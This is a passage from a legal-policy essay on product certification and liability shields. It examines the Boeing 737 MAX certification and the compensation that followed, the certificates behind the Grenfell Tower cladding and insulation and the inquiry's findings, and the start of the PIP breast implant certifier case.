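Lion Air's pilots therefore had no description of MCAS, the system that was pushing the aircraft's nose down. On the accident aircraft's previous flight, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not record what they had done. The next crew struggled with more than twenty activations and many other warnings before the aircraft dived. Boeing's belief that pilots could recover had some basis, since one crew did, but Boeing was wrong to treat recovery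 as dependable enough to replace a second sensor.

### What Boeing withheld and what the FAA could have found

Boeing did not conceal that MCAS existed. Its employees mentioned the software at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) summary of the inspector general's timeline. Boeing also told the committee that it had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA as new, and that FAA staff had watched the more powerful version operate during test flights.

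Boeing withheld the ten-second simulator result. The House staff called this inexcusable but conceded that no rule required Boeing to disclose it. Boeing also left the officials who set pilot training with outdated information about MCAS. Forkner may not have known about the redesign when he sent his email in March 2016. But later that year he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator, and in January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document.

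The design that the FAA certified included an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, after certification, Boeing established that the alert did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet, so most of the aircraft in service did not match the certified design. An authorized representative accepted a plan to leave the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

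The FAA could have discovered much of the rest. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS, but the certification engineers and the officials responsible for training said they did not. The agency had initially kept responsibility for two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It accepted one in December 2016 and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and delegated its final approval too. The FAA wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, none about MCAS.

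The documents would not have made the danger obvious. The international panel thought the documents did not explain how MCAS was built, what signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reports that the inspector general concluded Boeing failed to tell the FAA about the scope and possible safety effects of its changes. But an agency that receives an unclear safety analysis can send it back and keep asking questions.

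The standard itself was also faulty. The panel could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and correct a failure, and accident records suggested that pilots often take much longer. Even if Boeing had been fully candid, its design could still have passed, because the standard was based on faster reactions than many pilots have.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its approval of MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded, in a 2021 audit, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is a problem for proposals to deny a safe harbour only to companies that deceive the certifier. Deception contributed to the failure, but so did a rule based on poor evidence and an agency that delegated documents it had not understood.

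### Delegation after the 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new design, including how any system that acts without a pilot's command can fail. The law would almost certainly require disclosure of the ten-second test. It also bars the FAA from delegating its findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

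Under the Act, the FAA now also approves each employee who does delegated work and assigns them an adviser they can speak to directly. A manufacturer that interferes with these employees' work can be fined. Congress kept delegation, however, because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to replace it.

The rules were easier to change than the practice. The Department of Transportation OIG found in a 2021 audit that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but not impossible. The OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, both in areas where the FAA failed to catch the problems with MCAS. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to old designs, and the other is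 for clearer procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training.

The FAA also took back the inspection of finished aircraft. From November 2019 it issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, and in 2022 it began doing the same for the 787. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA has made delegation more conditional, but it still lets Boeing employees certify the company's aircraft.

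### Why the certificate did not bar the families' claims

No American statute gives the maker of a certified airliner a general defence against injury claims. Federal law describes the FAA's rules as minimum standards and preserves other legal remedies. Manufacturers have nevertheless argued for decades that certification preempts claims about an aircraft's design.

The leading decision against them is *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive*. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when the Cessna he was flying crashed shortly after take-off in North Carolina. His widow, Jill, blamed a badly designed carburettor that had let fuel leak in the engine. The engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, replied that the FAA had certified the design.

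The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled on the case twice. In 2016 it held that federal law does not exclude state law from the field of aircraft design, and that a manufacturer with a type certificate still has the ordinary duty to make a safe product. Lycoming then argued that a state could not punish it for failing to change a certified design, because federal law barred it from making changes without the FAA's approval. In 2018 the court rejected this argument by two votes to one, because Lycoming could have asked the FAA to approve a safer carburettor and had not shown that the agency would have refused. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2020.

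The manufacturers' better argument is that the FAA has more expertise than a jury. An FAA engineer considers how changing one part affects the whole aircraft, while a jury sees one part that failed in one crash. Different juries may also demand incompatible designs. The FAA took a middle position in the Sikkelee litigation, telling the court that a claim should fail if the agency had expressly approved the feature the plaintiff was challenging. This resembles Geistfeld's view that courts should defer to decisions a regulator has actually made.

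The MAX shows how hard that test would be to apply. The FAA approved an aircraft that contained MCAS, but Boeing's representatives approved the safety analyses. If a court treated their signatures as a federal decision about the single sensor, Boeing would escape liability by approving its own work. A court could avoid this by asking whether FAA engineers had considered the sensor and accepted the risk, and the evidence that House staff collected indicates that they had not.

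No court had to settle the point, because Boeing admitted liability to most of the Ethiopian Airlines families. They had sued in Illinois, where *Sikkelee* is not binding. A rule like the first version of California's SB 813 would have required the same families to prove intentional misconduct. The Texas presumption would have been easier to overcome, because a plaintiff can rebut it by showing that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. To show that, the families would have needed the simulator results and the emails, many of which became public through an 18-month congressional investigation, a kind of help few injured people can expect.

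### Boeing's admission, the settlements and the verdicts

In November 2021 Boeing reached an agreement with nearly all the families suing it in federal court in Chicago over the Ethiopian Airlines crash. It admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition and that this had caused the deaths. It accepted sole liability, so it could not blame the airline, the pilots or the supplier of the sensor. Boeing also agreed not to argue that foreign families should bring their claims in their own countries.

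In return, the families gave up punitive damages. Boeing might well have defeated those claims anyway, because Illinois did not then generally allow punitive damages for a wrongful death, and Washington State, where Boeing designed and built the MAX, allows them only when a statute authorizes them. But the families also lost the public trial that the claims would have brought, where Boeing's managers would have explained to a jury why MCAS had one sensor. Only the amount of compensation remained in dispute.

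Most families settled for undisclosed sums. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three young children and mother-in-law, settled in July 2025, a few days before his trial was due to start. By November 2025, Boeing had settled more than 90 per cent of the civil claims from the two crashes.

The first jury verdict came in the same month, when jurors in Chicago awarded $28.45 million over the death of Shikha Garg, a 32-year-old who worked for the United Nations. Under an agreement with Boeing, her family received $35.85 million including interest, and the company did not appeal. Later juries awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026.

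These large awards may have helped families who were still negotiating, but they are weak evidence of what the average family received. Few cases reach a verdict, and those that do are unusual. Families who settled in earlier years had no verdict to compare with Boeing's offers.

### A criminal case without a trial

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. On the same day the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing kept to its terms. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. This included $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the aircraft, $500 million for the families, or about $1.4 million for each person killed, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

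The families learned of the agreement only after it was complete. Almost a year earlier, the department had told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, held that the dead passengers' relatives were crime victims under federal law. He later ruled that the department had violated their right to be consulted, but that he had no power to rewrite the agreement.

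Forkner was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat whose colleagues had not told him about the changes to MCAS, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The verdict is consistent with Boeing's admission, because the company had accepted responsibility for its employees by contract, whereas the jury had to be sure of Forkner's intentions. But it suggests that the families would have struggled to overcome a liability shield with an exception only for intentional misconduct.

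The case against Boeing reopened in May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. According to the Department of Justice's official chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor.

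O'Connor set a trial for June 2025. In May, the Justice Department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including roughly $445 million for the families and $455 million for its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor doubted that the agreement served the public interest, but he dismissed the charge in November because he found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons.

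Some of the families asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit to intervene, but it refused on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone. They thought a video call in May 2025 had satisfied the families' right to be consulted about its replacement. The law on victims' rights also gave the court no jurisdiction to decide whether dropping the prosecution was a good idea.

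The ruling shows how limited crime victims' rights are in the United States. Prosecutors must listen to victims but do not have to follow their wishes, and victims cannot force a trial. In a civil claim, however, the families could decide whether to accept Boeing's offer. A shield that removed their civil claims would have left them dependent on prosecutors who preferred to settle.

### No claim against the FAA

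The FAA paid none of this compensation. A person can sue the federal government only if Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many negligence claims, but excludes those based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that involves judgement about public policy.

The Supreme Court applied this exclusion to aircraft certification in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory on a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed in a field, but smoke killed more than 120 people. The airline and many of the victims' families sued the United States, arguing that the FAA's predecessor had negligently certified a lavatory waste bin that did not meet the fire rules. The agency had probably never inspected the bin, because it checked only a sample of each manufacturer's work.

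The justices unanimously rejected the claims. The agency had a limited number of engineers and chose to use them for spot checks. A court that found the checks inadequate would be second-guessing that policy. The manufacturer had the duty to comply with the rules.

A later decision, *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), allows a narrow class of claims, those in which an agency ignored a specific mandatory instruction and so had no discretion to protect. This would have helped the MAX families little, because the inspector general found that the FAA had followed its process. The decisions they would most want to challenge, such as how many engineers to assign to Boeing and which analyses to delegate, closely resemble the spot checks in *Varig*. The Act also excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, a separate obstacle for anyone suing over a crash in Ethiopia.

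This immunity is defensible. If every certification error could lead to a claim against the Treasury, regulators might become slow and defensive, and taxpayers would insure private manufacturers. But the reasoning in *Varig* depends on somebody else being responsible for the product's safety. If a certificate also protected the manufacturer, injured people could sue neither the manufacturer nor the regulator.

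### American courts and a defendant that could pay

Only eight of the 157 people killed in Ethiopia were US citizens, and almost everyone on the Lion Air flight was Indonesian, so most families were not assured of access to an American court. US judges can dismiss a case that would be better heard in another country, and since *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) they have given less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. Damages abroad are often much lower, so Boeing's promise not to seek such a dismissal may have been worth more to the Ethiopian Airlines families than the punitive claims they gave up.

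The Lion Air families were in a weaker position. Soon after the crash, some signed releases that also covered claims against Boeing, in return for about $92,000 from the airline's insurers. Others sued in Chicago, where Boeing was prepared to argue that the cases belonged in Indonesia. The first to settle, in 2019, reportedly received at least $1.2 million for each victim. Some families did not receive their settlement money promptly, and in December 2020 a federal judge found that a Los Angeles law firm had failed to pass on at least $2 million of it to its Lion Air clients.

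The location of the crash also affected the claims. The Lion Air jet fell into the sea, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Death on the High Seas Act governed the remaining cases. Under that law, relatives have no right to a jury in these cases and cannot recover punitive damages. They can be compensated for financial losses and for lost care and companionship, but not for their grief or for what the passengers suffered before they died. The Chicago jury in Garg's case could consider both grief and suffering before death.

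All these claims depended on Boeing's ability to pay. If each of the 346 deaths had led to an award as large as the lowest of the three verdicts, the total would have been about $9.8 billion. Boeing lost $11.8 billion in 2024 but still raised more than $20 billion by selling new shares. It is one of the two dominant makers of large airliners and a major supplier to the US military, so investors had reason to expect it to survive.

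Other companies involved could have offered the families much less. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair business, had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air jet. In October 2019 the FAA revoked its repair certificate after finding, among other things, that the company had not shown it had the equipment and trained staff to do its work.

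## Grenfell Tower: certified cladding and the long wait for redress

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats in west London, spread to the outside wall and reached the top of the building within half an hour. The fire killed 72 people. During a refurbishment finished the year before, contractors had covered the tower in plastic insulation and aluminium-faced panels, all of which had certificates.

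The panels' certificate came from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that manufacturers pay to assess building products. No government agency approved the panels, whereas the FAA had approved the 737 MAX. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reconstructs the certificate's history from company emails, test reports and witness evidence. It is part of the final report of the public inquiry, which was led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick.

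### Two fire tests in 2004

The Building Regulations require a building's outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. Government guidance, Approved Document B, explains how to comply. For buildings over 18 metres tall, it called for an outer surface rated either Class 0, a British grade, or Class B on the European scale, which runs from A1, for materials that do not burn, down to F.

The panels were Reynobond 55 PE, made by the French arm of the American metals group Arconic. Each had a 3-millimetre core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two half-millimetre sheets of aluminium. Builders can rivet the panels flat to a frame, but for Grenfell Tower a fabricator folded the edges to make shallow trays, called cassettes, that hung on hidden rails.

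In December 2004 CSTB, the French national testing organisation for construction, tested the riveted and cassette forms of the panel for Arconic. The riveted form achieved Class B. The laboratory had to stop the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat, and it could not classify the cassette form.

Arconic's technical staff later said they had taken the cassette result for a fluke, because a cassette has fewer exposed edges. But a fabricator has to cut grooves in the aluminium to fold it, which exposes more plastic. The folds also trap molten polyethylene, and the panel loses its shape more easily in a fire. Arconic did not test a cassette again until 2011, yet it told customers that the product was Class B whichever way they fixed it. Even the riveted result was doubtful, because Claude Wehrle, a senior member of the technical team, wrote in 2016 that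 Arconic had obtained it by "arranging" the system to pass.

### What certificate 08/4510 said

Customers required a BBA certificate even though British law did not. In 2006 an Arconic sales manager thought housing could make up half of the company's British market, and noted that housing projects always needed a certificate.

The only British fire tests cited in Arconic's application were on a fire-retardant version of the panel. Its contract with the BBA, signed in March 2007, obliged it to disclose all test data and to report any new information immediately. That May the BBA's project manager, Hamo Gregorian, asked for fire data on the standard polyethylene panel. Wehrle sent him the test result for the riveted panel and called it "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE". The inquiry found that he had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette test. Arconic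 told no British certifier, laboratory or customer about that test before the fire. Arconic broke its contract by withholding the test, whereas Boeing had broken no rule when it kept its ten-second simulator result from the FAA.

The BBA had enough information to ask better questions. In its report on the riveted panel, the laboratory stated that Class B applied only to that form. Gregorian considered the fixing method irrelevant because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory, but builders do not install panels in that state. The BBA also asked the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, for advice about the back of the panel, then said it no longer needed help.

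The BBA issued certificate 08/4510 on 14 January 2008. It illustrated both fixing methods in the certificate without distinguishing between them and wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Neither Arconic nor the BBA had a Class 0 test result for this panel. BBA witnesses said the phrase only reflected the guidance, which accepted either Class 0 or Class B. They added that a careful reader would have noticed that the British test results came from fire-retardant samples. The inquiry agreed that a competent professional should have read the whole certificate, but held the BBA and Arconic jointly responsible for the misleading statement.

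The certificate also warned that panels in other colours might perform differently. The BBA understood it to cover three finishes, none of which was used on the tower. On that reading, the panels that burned were never certified, although Arconic used the certificate to sell panels in every colour.

### How the BBA missed the later tests

The BBA was supposed to review the certificate every three years. Over the same period, Arconic's own tests kept producing worse results.

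| Date | What Arconic learned | What the BBA did |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The laboratory stopped another cassette test in June and rated cassettes Class E in October | Confirmed the certificate in June |
| July 2013 | Riveted panels fell to Class C, and a third cassette test ended early | Began its next review in October |
| January 2014 | Arconic had both forms classified as E | Kept asking Arconic for information |
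| December 2014 | The laboratory rated riveted panels C and cassettes E | Closed the review in January 2015, leaving the certificate in force |

During the second review the BBA wrote to Arconic at least twelve times to ask whether anything had changed, but never got a proper answer. The reviewer who took over in late 2014 had a degree in materials engineering but no experience of cladding or fire regulations. On 22 January 2015 the BBA decided to finish the review using public information, such as Arconic's website and brochures. Its managers assumed that a product's fire rating stays the same unless the product changes, but European ratings expire after five years, so Arconic would have had to test again.

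The BBA could have suspended the certificate, but at the time it did not suspend certificates when a manufacturer failed to reply. An uncooperative manufacturer was therefore better off than one that submitted bad results. Summaries of the manufacturer's bad results had probably been on the French laboratory's website since December 2014, but the BBA did not consider checking there part of a review.

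The BBA reissued the certificate seven weeks after the fire, adding a height limit and excluding cassettes, but still rated the polyethylene panel Class B. In November 2018, the BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test from an expert's report to the inquiry, and it withdrew the certificate the following March.

### How the certificate reached the tower's contractors

On 3 February 2014 Wehrle told Arconic's sales staff that all forms of the panel were now Class E and that they could no longer use the Class B rating. Deborah French, who sold the panels in Britain, read the email but did not tell her customers. On 23 April she sent the BBA certificate, without comment, to Harley, the cladding subcontractor for Grenfell Tower. Harley passed it to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architects.

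French said she had thought only Class 0 counted in Britain and had not connected the email with the certificate. The inquiry did not accept that she had missed the connection, but it placed more blame on Wehrle, who knew how dangerous the cassettes were and did not tell the BBA about the new rating.

In 2007, an Arconic manager reported that a consultant had asked what responsibility a supplier would bear if a fire in a building with polyethylene-core cladding killed "60 to 70 persons". By April 2014, Arconic's customer database recorded that the tower would have cassette panels. The company supplied British customers with polyethylene panels unless they asked for the fire-retardant version, which cost more. From 2016, it told its French sales staff to offer only the fire-retardant version.

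### Insulation certificates that relied on one another

Approved Document B said that insulation on tall buildings should be of "limited combustibility", a standard that plastic foam cannot meet. The alternative was the BS 8414 test, which involved building a full-size section of the proposed wall and setting fire to it. A pass covered only the exact combination of materials tested.

Kingspan's K15, a phenolic foam, made up about 5 per cent of the tower's insulation. In May 2005 a wall containing K15 passed a fire test, but the foam was covered by cement-based boards that nobody would use on a real building. Kingspan changed the foam's formula in 2006 but kept relying on the 2005 result. Four walls containing the new foam failed fire tests in 2007 and 2008, and an internal report described the first test as a "raging inferno".

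Kingspan did not tell the BBA about the failures or the new formula. In its certificate of October 2008, the BBA stated that K15 "will not contribute to the development stages of a fire", a statement that no witness could explain. It also rated K15 Class 0, which the product on sale had never achieved, and repeated Kingspan's wording about the 2005 test. For buildings over 18 metres, it advised readers to consult the certificate holder, which was Kingspan.

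Kingspan then sought a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents the council departments that check building work. LABC gave the task to David Jones, a surveyor in Herefordshire, because his office was near the factory. His county had no buildings over 18 metres, and he told LABC that he lacked the expertise. Someone at LABC told him he could rely on the BBA certificate without checking the tests behind it. Two Kingspan managers met him and gave him the BBA certificate and a sales brochure. He then wrote that K15 "can be considered as a material of limited combustibility". The LABC panel that reviewed his work in 2009 missed the error.

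LABC's certificate went further than the BBA's, and Kingspan stopped trying to pass the fire test. A director of Rockwool, a rival manufacturer, complained to LABC in 2009 that the certificate was wrong. LABC's technical head dismissed the complaint without checking it. When LABC issued a new certificate in 2013, it cited its own 2009 summary, the BBA's 2008 certificate and another Kingspan brochure as evidence. Architects and inspectors who saw two certificates had reason to think that two bodies had examined K15, but neither had checked Kingspan's claims against the relevant tests.

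Most of the tower's insulation was RS5000, made by Celotex, which wanted some of Kingspan's business. Celotex had put Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate, in charge of the project. He saw that Kingspan was using a test of one wall to sell K15 for many others. In November 2013 he told his manager that doing the right thing would require "a complete re-education of the market". He also asked whether Celotex should accept that its foam did not belong behind most cladding.

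Celotex's first test wall failed in February 2014. For the second test, in May, staff placed fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards behind the cladding near the temperature sensors, and the wall passed. Celotex's marketing did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that the BRE employee who ran the test knew about the boards, which he denied.

Apps reports in *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* that LABC certified RS5000 as acceptable on buildings over 18 metres, and that the inspector who approved the insulation at Grenfell Tower looked at that certificate. Kingspan's success with misleading certificates gave Celotex a reason to copy it, so competition in this case worked against the "race to the top" that SB 813 promised.

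### The inquiry's findings and the replies

#### Manufacturers

The inquiry found that Arconic had followed a "sustained and deliberate strategy" of selling the panels using a claim about fire performance that it knew to be false. Arconic replied that the certificate recorded only what the panels could achieve, and that designers were responsible for deciding whether a product suited their building. The inquiry partly accepted the point about designers. But designers needed accurate information to decide properly, and they bought certified products because they expected the certificate to provide it. After the report came out, Arconic again denied that it had misled any certifier or customer.

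The inquiry also found that Kingspan had knowingly made false claims about K15 for years, and that Celotex had rigged its test. Kingspan apologised for past failings but stressed that the inquiry had not found them to be a cause of the disaster. Kingspan had learned only after the fire that K15 was on the tower. Celotex said that a wall built without the extra boards had since passed the same test, and that the staff involved had left. The later pass suggests that Celotex might have passed honestly the first time, but that result would not have covered Grenfell Tower, where the foam sat behind polyethylene panels.

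#### Certifiers

The inquiry criticised the BBA and LABC for trusting manufacturers and for giving technical work to people without the necessary knowledge, but it did not accuse either of dishonesty. The BBA had no expert on how materials react to fire at any time between its first assessment of Reynobond and the disaster.

Commercial pressure made this worse. LABC saw certification as a way to promote its brand. In 2014 it kept extending Kingspan's certificate without the relevant test evidence while preparing a quote to certify up to 30 more of the company's products. BRE had grown too close to its customers and put its finances ahead of "scientific rigour and independence". The inquiry also criticised UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers, for a lack of rigour.

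#### Government

The inquiry also blamed successive governments for decades of failure. In 2001 a fire test commissioned by the government showed that panels with polyethylene cores burned violently. Officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules. In 2013 a coroner who had investigated a fire that killed six people at Lakanal House in south London asked for Approved Document B to be revised, but officials left it unclear. The Class 0 standard measured how a surface burned and revealed little about the plastic behind it. An honest certifier applying that standard could still have approved dangerous products, as the FAA could have under its guidance on pilots' reactions.

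### What the bereaved, survivors and residents recovered

More than 900 people sued 22 defendants in the High Court in London. *Abdel-Kader & Ors v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea & Ors* (2022) lists manufacturers, contractors, the architects, the council, two ministries and the London Fire Commissioner, but not the BBA or LABC.

The parties settled in April 2023. *Judge approves £150 million settlement of Grenfell compensation claims* (Farmer, 2023) reports that the defendants agreed to pay about £150 million to settle about 900 cases. They also promised about £50 million for a "restorative justice project" for the community, of which the government would provide about £25 million and Arconic about £6 million. The parties did not announce how they divided the main sum. Celotex contributed "without admission of liability", according to Global Insulation's *Settlement reached in Grenfell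 Tower civil court case* (2023).

The lawyers divided the money according to individual circumstances; an equal split would have given each claimant about £167,000. The Chicago payment over Shikha Garg's death, $35.85 million, equalled almost a fifth of the whole £150 million. Many of the Grenfell claimants had not lost a relative, and Garg's case was unusual, but the law also explains part of the difference. For a death in 2017, English law fixed compensation for grief at £12,980, which only a spouse or civil partner, or the parents of an unmarried child under 18, could claim.

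The settlement also required the defendants to fund a "testimony week", held in 2024, at which survivors and relatives could describe their experiences to the organisations they had sued. The claimants' barrister, Richard Hermer, told the judge that the settlement "does not secure accountability". The claimants settled more than a year before the inquiry published its findings against the manufacturers.

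#### Claims in the United States

In June 2019 survivors and the relatives of most of those who died filed suit in Philadelphia against Arconic, Celotex and Whirlpool, whose fridge-freezer had caught fire. Under American law they could have a jury trial and might win much larger damages. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2020 because he thought England was the better place to hear it. The appeals court that had decided *Sikkelee* upheld the dismissal in 2022. Unlike Boeing, the Grenfell defendants had not promised to forgo the argument that the case should be heard in another country.

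Investors fared better in American courts. Buyers of Arconic's shares claimed the company had misled them about the risks of its panels, and settled for $74 million in 2023.

#### The criminal investigation

On 30 September 2026, more than nine years after the fire, the Metropolitan Police said it had sent prosecutors its full files on 54 people and 20 organisations. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. According to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026), prosecutors have promised to decide on charges before the tenth anniversary in June 2027. They had earlier said they did not expect to decide before the end of 2026.

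Apps (2026), in *Grenfell police investigation moves forward; supported housing reform; shared ownership buybacks*, calls the new timetable ambitious, since the police summaries alone run to more than four million words. Only the borough council, the housing ministry and the London Fire Brigade have confirmed that prosecutors hold files on them. The council could be charged with corporate manslaughter, for which the main penalty is a fine. Individuals can go to prison for manslaughter, but prosecutors would have to connect each person's conduct to the deaths through a long series of decisions by others.

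Some of the evidence will be unavailable to prosecutors. To encourage witnesses to speak, the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' inquiry testimony against them. Wehrle still declined to appear, citing a French law that restricts giving commercial information to foreign proceedings.

### Who pays to replace the cladding

Thousands of other buildings had dangerous walls. In November 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, estimated that repairing residential buildings over 11 metres tall in England would cost about £16.6 billion. The government had capped the taxpayer's net contribution at £5.1 billion. Much of the rest was to come from developers, who had agreed to repair buildings they had worked on, and from a levy on new homes. Social landlords and private owners also paid, and some flat owners had received large bills before Parliament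 limited what landlords could charge them. In 2022 ministers also asked product manufacturers for money, but did not reach an agreement with them like the one with developers.

Lawsuits over the cost could be disappointing. Camden, another London council, evacuated towers on its Chalcots Estate soon after the Grenfell fire and sued companies involved in the towers' refurbishment and management. It settled for £19 million, with no admission of liability, partly because the defendants might not have been able to pay a judgment.

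### New claims against product makers

Before 2022, a flat owner whose building had dangerous panels usually had no claim against the manufacturer. The owner had no contract with the manufacturer, and English negligence law does not normally compensate people for the cost of repairing a defective building that has not yet injured anyone.

The Building Safety Act 2022 created a claim for this situation. The claimant must show that a company broke a legal requirement for a construction product, made a misleading statement when marketing or supplying it, or manufactured a product that was inherently defective. The claimant must also show that the product was installed in a building with at least one home, and that the company's conduct helped make the building or a home in it unfit to live in. The company is then liable for personal injury, property damage and financial loss.

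Claimants have 15 years to sue, or 30 years for cladding on buildings finished before 28 June 2022, so an owner whose building received panels in 2008 could sue until 2038. The Act contains no exception for certified products. Promoting a product with a certificate the manufacturer knows to be misleading could even be one of the grounds for a claim.

The right belongs only to people with a legal interest in the building, such as owners and tenants. A visitor hurt in a fire, or a victim's relative who lived elsewhere, would have to rely on older law. Having 30 years to sue is also worth little if the manufacturer has closed or has no money.

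### Reforming product certification

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator assess products and issue the certificates itself. Each certificate should include all the test results that support it, and manufacturers should have to give the regulator a product's full testing history. The last requirement is aimed at what Arconic did, which was to give the BBA only one result from a pair of tests carried out on the same day.

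In February 2025 the government agreed to create a single regulator but declined to let it certify products, arguing that this would give the regulator a conflict of interest. It published a green paper (a consultation on possible laws) proposing stricter oversight of testers and certifiers and a general safety duty for construction products, most of which had no specific regulation. The government's objection is reasonable, since a regulator that had approved a product might be slow to admit a mistake. But if private certifiers still depend on manufacturers' fees, the regulator will need to check some of their work against the original test results.

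### What a shield would have changed

Under English law, the BBA certificate for Arconic's panels did not protect the company from injury claims. If the first version of SB 813 had applied to building products, the certificate would have been a defence, because it was in force on the night of the fire. Arconic could have argued that the certificate covered the panels' colour and cassette form. If the court had agreed, the claimants would have had to prove intentional misconduct.

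The victims might have succeeded, given the emails that the inquiry found. But the police had obtained many of Arconic's documents and witness statements under two European Investigation Orders, a power that private claimants do not have. Arconic's president accepted that the cassette test would probably have stayed secret without the fire. After a smaller fire, with no public inquiry or large police investigation, the victims would probably have lost because of a certificate that Arconic had obtained by hiding the test.

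A better shield would not protect manufacturers that mislead the certifier. The Texas presumption has such an exception, but it concerns information withheld from the government, and Arconic withheld information from a private body. Legislators who let private certificates trigger a shield would need to extend the exception to information withheld from private certifiers.

Supporters could argue that the risk of losing such a shield might encourage honesty in a manufacturer that expects someone to discover a hidden bad result. But Arconic kept the cassette tests from the BBA for more than a decade, even though it already risked losing the certificate on which its British sales depended.

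The exception would also leave defendants who had deceived nobody protected. A shield attached to the product, like SB 813's original defence, could have covered the contractors, the architects and the council as well as Arconic. The inquiry thought that competent professionals should have read the BBA certificate more carefully. Under the shield, their carelessness would not have made them liable, and Arconic's dishonesty would not necessarily have removed their protection. The victims could then have recovered damages only from Arconic, if it still had the money to pay.

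## PIP breast implants: suing the certifier when the maker is bankrupt

In March 2010, government inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had filled many of its implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The company went into liquidation two weeks later, on 30 March. Surgeons had used its implants in about 300,000 operations in 65 countries, according to Courthouse News. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison and fined him €75,000, Foo reported for Reuters.

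The victims could expect little from PIP, which was in liquidation, so they turned to two companies that could still pay: Allianz, PIP's insurer, and TÜV Rheinland, the German testing group that had certified it.

### What the certifier checked

PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell breast implants in Europe, but it did not need approval from a government agency. Notified bodies are private organisations that European states authorise to assess products before they carry the CE mark. The mark declares that a product meets European rules. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, and PIP had used TÜV Rheinland since 1997.

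In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out the certifier's duties. TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design dossier, which described the implant and how PIP would make it. It also had to audit PIP's quality system (its procedures for design, manufacture and inspection) and return periodically to check that PIP followed it. TÜV Rheinland could ask for tests or visit unannounced, but the law did not require it to do either routinely.

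PIP submitted its dossier in February 2004, after the European Union had moved breast implants into its highest risk class. TÜV Rheinland approved the dossier less than three weeks later. It named a gel made by the American company NuSil, but PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002. As a result, many women received implants that differed from the one certified.

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, reports that PIP employees hid the unapproved gel when they knew auditors were coming, and that the company removed purchases of it from its computer records.

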